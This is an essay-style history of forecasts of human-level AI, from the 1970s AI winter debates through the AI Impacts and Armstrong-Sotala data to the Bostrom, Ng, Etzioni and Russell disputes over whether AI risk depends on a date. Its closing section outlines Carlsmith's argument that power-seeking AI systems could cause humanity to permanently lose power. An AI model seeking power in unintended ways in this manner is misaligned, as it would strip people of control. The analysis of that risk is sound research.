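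Broken promises probably did cost the field money, but most were promises of translators and speech systems within a few years. A funder who cancelled a contract because the product didn't work may have had no opinion on whether machines would match people by 1980. Lighthill is the clearest case of a reviewer who held the grander forecasts against the field, and Haigh thinks it unclear whether Lighthill's report had much effect outside Britain.

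Historians also disagree about whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. In the histories Muehlhauser compared, Russell and Norvig describe a "dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who worked through the period, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 the "boomtimes". The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and said the problems began to look harder a few years later.

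Haigh denies that there was a first AI winter. He looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh suspects that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

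His figures show that interest in AI was growing, but they don't measure funding, since people can join a society without a research grant. The two accounts are compatible if the biggest laboratories lost money while many more people elsewhere took up the subject. In that case, disappointment with the early forecasts may have reduced funding, but it did not stop people from entering the field.

### Expert systems

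Funding returned in the early 1980s for a more modest kind of program, the expert system, which imitates the decisions of a specialist in one narrow subject. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change.

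The most famous example was XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers to fill customers' orders. It started with 480 rules. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Governments also backed AI. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers. Two years later, DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative and chose self-driving military vehicles as a test.

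Muehlhauser concluded that this excitement was mostly about narrow commercial products rather than human-level AI. A 1982 *Fortune* article, for example, began by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but then described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, told the magazine he worried that "romantic expectations" would lead to another great disappointment.

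Doug Lenat hoped for more. He wanted his project, Cyc, to contain enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that writing down the starting knowledge would take about 2,000 years of human effort, and according to Haigh he received more than $500 million to try. The project continued for decades but did not achieve this goal. Some customers also expected a great deal from ordinary expert systems. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, met a property developer who believed that these systems already contained everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person".

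### The warning of 1984

Schank told this story on a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and that this would end in disaster.

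McDermott then described the worst case, in which, five years later, DARPA's vehicles had failed to drive, the Japanese project had led nowhere and every start-up had gone bankrupt. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". The comparison was with nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott's wording suggests that colleagues were already using the term, though histories often credit the panel with coining it.

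Schank admitted that he too had promised too much. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that his goals were very hard, and Schank had answered that he could reach them in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that even fifty years might not be enough. He worried less about the press than about large companies, which he expected to hire people who had read one book about AI, get poor results and complain to senior officials at the Defense Department.

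He also complained that researchers' expectations had become too low. He thought they were leaving the hard scientific problems in order to build products, and that students might come to think a doctorate meant building another expert system. If he was right, the field was overselling its products while neglecting the research that human-level AI would need.

McDermott did not think the worst case, or even a milder version of it, was likely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more optimistic still and argued that government funding, once started, was likely to continue for a time. But DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, and companies found that expert systems needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation employed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and their infrastructure, and few other companies could afford to do the same. Haigh says that by the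 end of the decade events were following McDermott's description. McDermott had therefore badly underestimated the probability of the outcome he described. Haigh regards the two-decade slump that followed as the real AI winter.

The panel also discussed public fear. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just attended a seminar where people from many walks of life talked about AI. They feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine, but Waldrop did not list human extinction among their fears. He thought exaggerated fears went together with exaggerated hopes, but he told researchers to take the fears seriously because they were "not groundless".

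### Twenty years with few dates

By the late 1970s, prominent researchers were more likely to describe what AI lacked than to predict a date. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, and that "you want the Einsteins first". Minsky and Schank told *Fortune* in 1984 that important advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

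Muehlhauser examined a search for predictions of human-level AI that found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and the third was by the AI scientist David Waltz. Muehlhauser also knew of no expert survey on the question between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005.

Three is probably an undercount, since Muehlhauser found several other forecasts that the search had missed. Lighthill's correspondents also made predictions in 1972, though in private letters. Even so, the gap is a problem for the twenty-year claim. If hardly anyone gave a date for two decades, a critic needs other evidence of what researchers expected in those years. They may have privately thought AGI was twenty years away, or a hundred, or not thought about it much.

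### How to calculate a date from computing power

Moravec and Waltz did not base their forecasts on the success of expert systems. Both extended the trend in computing power until it reached their estimate of the power of the human brain, a method that needs three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second.
2. Find out how many operations per second an affordable computer performs, and how long that number takes to double.
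3. Count the doublings needed for the computer to match the brain, and convert them into years.

If the brain performs *B* operations per second, the computer performs *C*, and *C* doubles every *d* years, the computer will match the brain's speed in *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*) years.

Some round numbers, which are not Moravec's or Waltz's, illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the brain performs a thousand trillion operations per second and an affordable computer in 1985 performs a billion. The brain is then a million times faster, a gap of about twenty doublings. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, an affordable computer would match the brain's speed after thirty years, in 2015.

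This forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated speed of the brain. If the brain is a thousand times faster than the forecaster thought, the computer needs ten more doublings, which take fifteen years. In 1963 Claude Shannon put the number of neurons in the brain at about ten billion, but the modern figure is 86 billion. If the estimated speed is proportional to the number of neurons, correcting that error adds just over three doublings, or less than five years. A small change in the growth rate can matter more. If computers double in speed every two years instead of every eighteen months, the forecast moves from 2015 to 2025.

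The method also gives a date that doesn't move as time passes. Someone who repeated the calculation in 1995, with the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the same rate of growth, would again get 2015, so the wait would have fallen from thirty years to twenty. The date moves later only if the forecaster changes one of the numbers or finds that the trend has slowed.

### The missing ideas

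The calculation estimates when a computer will be as fast as a brain. Treating that date as the date of human-level AI assumes that people will know how to program the computer by then, either because they need no important new ideas or because they will find those ideas in time.

Shannon had written in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up". Lighthill similarly objected that in proving theorems, the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers. When McCarthy demanded Einsteins, he too was saying that machines were not the main thing missing.

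Computing power has mattered more than these objections suggest. Minsky and Schank observed in 1984 that expert systems relied largely on programming techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, have a similar history. A standard AI textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. Haigh traces today's deep learning, which uses large neural networks, to work that began in the 1980s. That work went by names such as machine learning and pattern recognition because mainstream AI researchers had little interest in it. Deep learning became dominant in the 2010s, when researchers had far more data and much faster computers.

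But researchers also had new ideas. In the 1960s nobody knew how to train a neural network with several layers, and a faster computer would not have solved that problem. Researchers worked it out later, and in 2017 they invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Someone in the 1980s extending a graph of computer speeds had no way to estimate how long these inventions would take.

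A date calculated from computing power is therefore only a rough guide. AGI could arrive later if researchers still lack an important idea, or earlier if a well-designed program needs fewer operations than a brain, since brains did not evolve to be easy to imitate on a computer.

### The futurists and the danger

In the 1990s a new group began to publish dates for AGI. Muehlhauser describes them as a fairly tight-knit set of futurists who talked on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did. They discussed the technological singularity and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Yudkowsky, who later helped found MIRI, was an active participant. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of superhuman machines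 to a wider audience in this period.

These futurists account for 18 of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined. Another 23 come from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. His interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, Nilsson, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Only five of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists.

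The collection probably suffers from selection bias, meaning that the forecasts we can find are not typical of what people believed. Contractors working with MIRI assembled it, and MIRI had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suggests that people with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. The futurists also talked to each other, so 18 similar dates from them would be much weaker evidence than 18 from people who had never met.

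These circles linked predicted dates more closely to warnings. Kruel's interview series was about risks from AI, so his interviewees gave their dates while discussing those risks. A reader could easily read the date and the warning as a single prediction, and take the warning less seriously once the date had passed.

Yudkowsky kept his warning and his forecast further apart, at least by 2009. His window of one to ten decades is so wide that the warning can hardly have depended on a particular year. Calculations from computing power can suggest when a machine might match the speed of a brain, but nobody can use them to work out what the machine would try to do, so they don't help in judging the danger.

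## 2012 to 2016: testing the claim that AGI is always twenty years away

Individual examples cannot show whether forecasters have always placed AGI about twenty years ahead. Simon's 1960 forecast fits the claim, but McCarthy's "five to five hundred years" does not. A fair test needs a large collection of forecasts, chosen without regard to whether they were right.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first serious attempt to test the claim. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) from literature going back to 1950. Many were conditional forecasts, plans for building AI or arguments that nobody could build it, and only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

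### Turning statements into years

Few of the 95 forecasters had named a single year and said how confident they were. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each statement to one year by a set of rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the statement summarised the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
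- If the forecast was for AI somewhat below or far above the human level, he used its date unchanged. There were few of these, and about as many of one kind as of the other.

The rules discard a lot of information. They would turn Yudkowsky's window of one to ten decades from 2009 into the year 2064, although he gave no reason to single out that year.

Whether a forecast supports the twenty-year claim can also depend on the rule used to interpret it. Armstrong had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline. If "within forty years" is a range, its midpoint is twenty years ahead, which supports the claim, but if it is a deadline, the forecast is forty years ahead, which counts against the claim.

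### A third of the forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the forecasts as expert because the people who made them worked in AI research, software development or another relevant field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and amateurs. Twenty-one of the expert forecasts (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert forecasts (39%).

Experts most often predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away, but 41 of the 62 expert forecasts fell outside that range. Armstrong and Sotala call the result "weak evidence" that experts prefer the range. Their conclusion, however, describes a systematic preference, which is too strong a claim when only a third of the forecasts fall within it.

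They also did not estimate how many forecasts would fall in the range if experts had no preference for it. If the forecasts were spread evenly over the next fifty years, any ten-year stretch would contain a fifth of them, or about 12 of the 62. The actual number was 21. That is probably too many for chance alone, but there is no reason to expect an even spread. Several forecasters extended the same trend in computing power, for example, and similar calculations made around the same time will give similar dates.

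One popular explanation for the cluster is that a date twenty years off serves the forecaster's career, because it is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong before the forecaster retires. This doesn't easily explain why journalists and amateurs, who have no AI careers to protect, chose the range at least as often as experts did, though they may have repeated what experts told them. Armstrong and Sotala suspect that both groups arrived at their dates through similar psychological processes, but they admit that experts could still be more accurate.

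The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence against the forecasts than the cluster is. Gaps of fifty years between expert dates were common, and three experts chose years after 2100. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AGI arrives. We therefore already know that many of the forecasts are bad.

### Predicting AI just before one's own death

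A rival theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named it the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

Kelly (2007) writes in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that some of Maes's colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers (uploading). For a 1993 talk, she compared the dates people had publicly predicted for uploading with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check this.

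Kelly then collected predictions of the singularity himself. In half of them, it came before the forecaster's death, assuming everyone lives to 100. That assumption is generous because it gives a forty-year-old forecaster another sixty years, and most of the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected were for less than sixty years ahead.

Kelly's law is that most hopeful predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI at the very end of their lives. This version fails, because only 12 (22%) of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate a life expectancy put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after.

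AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the data. If people predicted AI for the end of their lives, a forecaster of thirty would expect to wait about fifty years and a forecaster of sixty about twenty, so older people would give much shorter waits. In fact age and predicted wait had a correlation of −0.017, which is almost exactly zero. (Correlations run from −1 to 1.)

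Neither test rules out Kelly's looser version, since a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old can both expect AI in twenty years and hope to see it. But the looser version is hard to distinguish from a general habit of predicting fairly near dates. AI Impacts suggests that the theory might still hold for uploading, even though it seems to fail for human-level AI, because uploading could directly save the forecaster's life and human-level AI would not.

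### Why experts might be bad at this

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they counted any predictions. They drew on psychological research showing that experts do best at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, with quick feedback on their mistakes. A weather forecaster, for instance, learns the next day whether it rained.

People who predict AGI have almost none of these advantages. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and most forecasters won't learn how accurate they were for decades. Armstrong and Sotala found only one advantage that clearly applied, which was that people expect and tolerate some errors.

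Forecasters can partly make up for this. They can break the problem into smaller questions, build a model and test it against data, or make interim predictions that can be checked sooner. A simple model built from an expert's own criteria often does better than the expert's direct judgement. Some of the forecasters in the database worked this way, but a surprising number relied on intuition. Armstrong and Sotala give Good's guess of 1962 as an example.

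They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people can predict it fairly well. Video-game studios often announce release dates that are too early, but the dates are seldom absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, even though they know exactly what needs proving. If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, forecasters don't even know what those ideas are about.

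Forecasts based on grind are not automatically better, because people who extended graphs of computing power often failed to show that AGI needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala thought whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, was one of the few convincing cases for such a forecast.

They advised dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline, whether it predicted a late date or an early one. Someone who was sure in 2012 that AGI was at least fifty years away had no better feedback than someone who was sure it would take ten years.

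### AI Impacts cleans the data

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the collection. The researchers removed summaries of large surveys, duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and statements that did not seem to be about general AI. They also removed some entries that had apparently been gathered in a biased way and added a few missing forecasts. The revised version contains 65 predictions.

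They then reread the statements and recorded, for each one, the first year by which the forecaster seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's midpoint rule can put them fifty years apart. The new reading also has a weakness, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if she expects it by 2050. The median date was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under the new reading, a difference due only to how researchers interpreted the statements.

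The median wait in the revised data was about thirty years, which counts against the claim that it is always twenty. But the claim also implies that the wait never gets shorter, whatever its length. If everyone since 1950 had predicted AGI for 2040, the predicted wait would have fallen by one year every year, and its correlation with the date of the forecast would have been −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which means that later forecasters expected, if anything, a slightly longer wait.

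Forecasts made before and after 2000 also look similar. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods. The evidence therefore gives more support to the criticism that the predicted date recedes than to the claim that it is always twenty years away.

The data are limited, however. AI Impacts compared about 18 forecasts from before 2000 with 41 from after, and most of the collection dates from a period of a decade or two. With groups this small, a standard statistical test would detect a difference only if it reached almost 40 percentage points, so it could miss a large difference between the two periods.

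However, all six forecasts from before 1980 gave a wait below the median of thirty years. Half of all forecasts fall below the median by definition, so the chance of all six doing so is one in 64, or 1.6%. The first forecasters were probably more hopeful than later ones, which would mean that forecasters responded to the early disappointments by predicting longer waits. But Michie's 1972 poll suggests that the first forecasters were also more hopeful than their own colleagues.

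### The effect of who makes the forecasts

Since 2000, people in different lines of work have predicted very different dates for AGI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares the predictions of AGI researchers with those of other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else.

| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
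| Futurists | 6 | About 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median prediction among AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than among other AI researchers. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

These forecasts date from roughly 2000 to 2012, so a median of 2033 was 21 to 33 years away when people gave it, and a median of 2051 was 39 to 51 years away. The twenty-year claim describes AGI specialists and futurists fairly well, but it describes AI researchers in general poorly.

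AI Impacts offers selection bias as one explanation. Suppose a hundred equally well-informed people guess dates from 2030 to 2100. If those with the earliest guesses are the most likely to choose a career in AGI, the median guess among AGI researchers will be earlier than the whole group's, even though nobody has reasoned badly. The same bias can arise when people decide whether to go into AI at all. Because AI and AGI researchers make most of the recorded forecasts, the forecasts as a whole would then be too early, possibly by decades.

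AGI researchers might instead give earlier dates because they know more about AGI. AI Impacts says this is hard to rule out, and treats the gap of about two decades between their predictions and those of other AI researchers as an upper limit on the bias.

Public forecasts also come only from people who chose to make them. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The difference seemed to be on the order of a decade. A critic who collects published forecasts is therefore likely to find people who expected AGI sooner than their field did.

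Muehlhauser had a more basic objection, that the sample is too narrow. The earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s and Kruel's interviewees together account for 46 of the 65 forecasts. (His page gives the number of remaining forecasts as 29, which must be a misprint for 19.)

The compilers had also often worked without the original texts, and Muehlhauser has frequently found that secondary sources in this field differ from the originals. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection. Although it shows no strong cluster, the collection therefore cannot establish whether experts always say twenty years.

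### What expired dates can prove

By 2012, the deadlines of 15 forecasts in the original database had passed. Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted number of years until AGI had much the same distribution in these failed forecasts as in the others, and concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

AI Impacts thinks this inference is wrong, because short forecasts expire first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts, so the failed forecasts are shorter on average than the full set.

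If nine more people made forecasts in 2010 and the whole collection then had the same distribution as the failures, six of the nine would have to say ten years, three twenty and none thirty. The new forecasters would have to predict much shorter timelines than the old ones. A match between failed forecasts and all forecasts therefore suggests that people have changed how they forecast, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala took it to mean. The match is also rough, because with only 15 failures, moving a single forecast changes a share by almost seven percentage points. The direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 is better evidence that forecasting habits have stayed the same.

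A predicted date for AGI can pass without AGI either because AGI is late or because it will never come. Missed dates therefore don't show by themselves that AGI is impossible or at least extremely remote, though critics often use them to argue this.

Suppose that in 1950 someone saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2000, a 40% chance that it would come later and a 10% chance that it would never come. When 2000 ends without AGI, the first possibility is gone. The other two now have to add up to 100%, so "later" rises to 80% and "never" to 20%. Both probabilities have doubled, so "later" is still four times as likely as "never". Counting more missed dates from the same period would not change that ratio. People need another kind of evidence to tell "later" from "never", such as whether machines are gaining the abilities that AGI would require.

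A predicted date that keeps receding can be reasonable. Suppose the chance of someone building AGI is 3.4% every year. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then about 50%, and if it has not arrived after ten years, the chance for the following twenty is still about 50%. A forecaster who believed this would give a median date twenty years ahead in 1950, in 1970 and in 2010 without any error in reasoning. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable probability distributions look the same after time has passed.

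But such a forecaster should eventually have doubts. If the yearly chance of AGI was 3.4%, the probability of sixty years without it was one in eight (a half for each twenty years). That is low enough to suggest that the yearly chance was smaller, at least for most of the period, but not nearly low enough to refute the 3.4% figure. Missed dates can therefore justify predicting a later date. They give much less support to the idea that AGI will never arrive, and they cannot rule out that the yearly chance has risen since.

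### Errors in the other direction

People who defend AGI forecasts often point out that experts have also been far too pessimistic, and they often cite Wilbur Wright. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in 1903, and Wright said the shock had made him avoid all predictions since.

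That was not quite true. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, Wright said he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also mocked three men who had forecast two years earlier that somebody in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days later, the French aviator Henri Farman won the Grand Prix d'Aviation with a circular flight of more than a kilometre. Whether he had solved the problem "independently" is debatable, but Wright's confidence looks a little misplaced. The three men had been too optimistic about the same question, so aviation offers examples of both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism.

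The other favourite is Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard tells the original story in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, Szilard wanted Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction and a bomb. The physicist Isidor Rabi passed on the message and reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When they asked Fermi to explain, he said that there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and that by remote he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

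In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons that a chain reaction would need, and Fermi's experiment also detected them. The physicist Herbert Anderson, who worked on Fermi's reactor, dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

However, Fermi gave a probability of ten per cent, not a date, and one outcome cannot show that this estimate was wrong. The story also comes from Szilard, who had argued against Fermi and was recalling it years later.

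Yudkowsky and Soares retell the conversation in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another part of the online supplement to their book, and write that "Fermi reconsidered" after Rabi's reply. Szilard remembered it differently. He wrote that it marked a difference between him and Fermi that lasted throughout the affair. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

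Szilard's own change of mind is probably a better example of how hard insight is to predict. He had been thinking about chain reactions for years, and harder than anyone else, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application because he could not make the process work. Early in January the physicist Eugene Wigner told him that uranium splits, which made the idea practical, and on 26 January Szilard sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

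A sceptic could fairly object that these cases are also hand-picked. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists Wright's remark next to a 1903 *New York Times* editorial predicting that a working flying machine would take one million to ten million years to develop. People rarely publish lists of cautious forecasts that turned out about right. The Wright and Szilard cases are enough to show that a leading expert can be very pessimistic shortly before success, but not how often this happens. Critics who collect failed AI forecasts likewise can't show from those examples how often such forecasts fail.

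Scoring a complete list avoids some of this. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered likely by 2000, and they seem to have expected 90 to 95 of them to arrive. Open Philanthropy reports that about 45 did, although the judges found many of the forecasts too ambiguous to score easily. This supports the suspicion that people who forecast technology tend to be too optimistic. But a list of things due by 2000 can reveal only forecasts whose dates were too early. An invention that arrived far sooner than expected counts as a success, and one that nobody thought of isn't on the list.

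## 2014 onwards: does the risk argument need a date?

People who dismiss existential risk from AI because old AGI forecasts failed assume that the warning depends on those forecasts. The public argument over that assumption began with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are.

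Bostrom largely accepted the twenty-year claim. He wrote that early researchers often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the date had since receded "at a rate of one year per year". The forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected only weakly support this. Bostrom called two decades a "sweet spot" for forecasters, partly because their careers may be nearly over by then and partly because it leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe.

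In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom denied that the record of AGI predictions shows AGI to be impossible, since one can't infer from it how much of the problem remains. The surveys he used gave combined medians of a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought these gave too little weight to later dates. He drew only the "weak conclusion" that human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and that the subject deserved a closer look. He wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict its date with precision.

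Bostrom has been less cautious about dates elsewhere. In the 1990s, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, partly by comparing computers with the processing power of the brain. Bostrom now writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". These opinions are compatible with the book, because someone can believe that dangerous machines are coming soon without relying on that belief to argue that they are dangerous.

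### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the problem was too distant to work on. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a shorter version from a conference that March: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

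Ng's longer version is the better argument. He granted that overpopulation on Mars might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he gives the same range for general intelligence. He objected that he did not know how to work productively on something so far away. That combines two independent claims, one about the date and one about the usefulness of early work. Researchers might have no idea where to start even if AGI were fifteen years away, or might already be able to do something useful even if it were three hundred years away.

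McCarthy had said much the same in 1972, but Ng had more evidence about the technology. He pointed out that translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than any person could in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people do. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of expert surveys and carried out his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he had a single question sent to 193 fellows of the main American AI association, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty replied:

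| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He reported the results in September 2016 in an article whose subtitle claimed that, among the people who should really know, few believed AI was a threat to humanity.

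Two months later the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he saw no danger. The same logic, they wrote, would mean that people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

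They were also right that the new results were consistent with Bostrom's. The highly cited researchers in his survey had a median date of 2050 for human-level machines, and saw only a 50% chance of superintelligence in the thirty years after that. Most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. Bostrom's survey did ask about consequences, and more than half of this group saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. But that figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance, so we can't use it to work out how many feared extinction.

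In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting someone who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said they still disagreed about many details. He was less dismissive of the risk than his article suggested. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about in "the 50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame". Etzioni and Bostrom therefore both thought the wait could be long and the danger deserved some thought, and they disagreed mainly about whether it deserved much attention yet.

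### Russell's asteroid

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell argued that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long it will take to solve as well as when it will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

If the danger from AI arrives in year *A* and preparation takes *L* years, work must begin by *A* − *L*. An asteroid due in 2069 that takes fifty years to deflect requires a start in 2019. Ng and Etzioni gave reasons to think that *A* was late, but that doesn't justify waiting unless *L* is short. Like them, Brookings did not estimate *L* when it concluded in 2025 that there was "still plenty of time" to solve the problem because superintelligence was remote.

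Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell's asteroid comparison also favours his side, because astronomers would know the asteroid's size, path and date of arrival, and engineers could start designing something to push it. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Russell's Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, that we are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant technology, and that Russell has not made "a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask". This objection is the stronger half of Ng's argument, and Russell's comparison doesn't address it.

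Russell answers that researchers can already see the flaw in what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People can't specify everything they care about, so a sufficiently capable machine might do great harm while achieving exactly what they asked for. Research on this problem now could help if future systems still work this way, but much of it may be wasted if they work very differently.

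### Which premises contain a date

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as six premises in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). This form makes the argument's dates easy to find. The report concerns AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power. The probabilities below come from EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, and each assumes the earlier premises are true.

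| Premise | Probability | Does it need a date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Yes |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | No |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | No |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause serious harm | 65% | Only as a deadline |
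| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Only as a deadline |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Carlsmith put "by 2070" in front of his whole list of premises, but only the first is a forecast of when the technology will arrive. In premises 4 and 5, the date is just a deadline for events that would follow the technology's arrival. The other three premises are about incentives, engineering and value.

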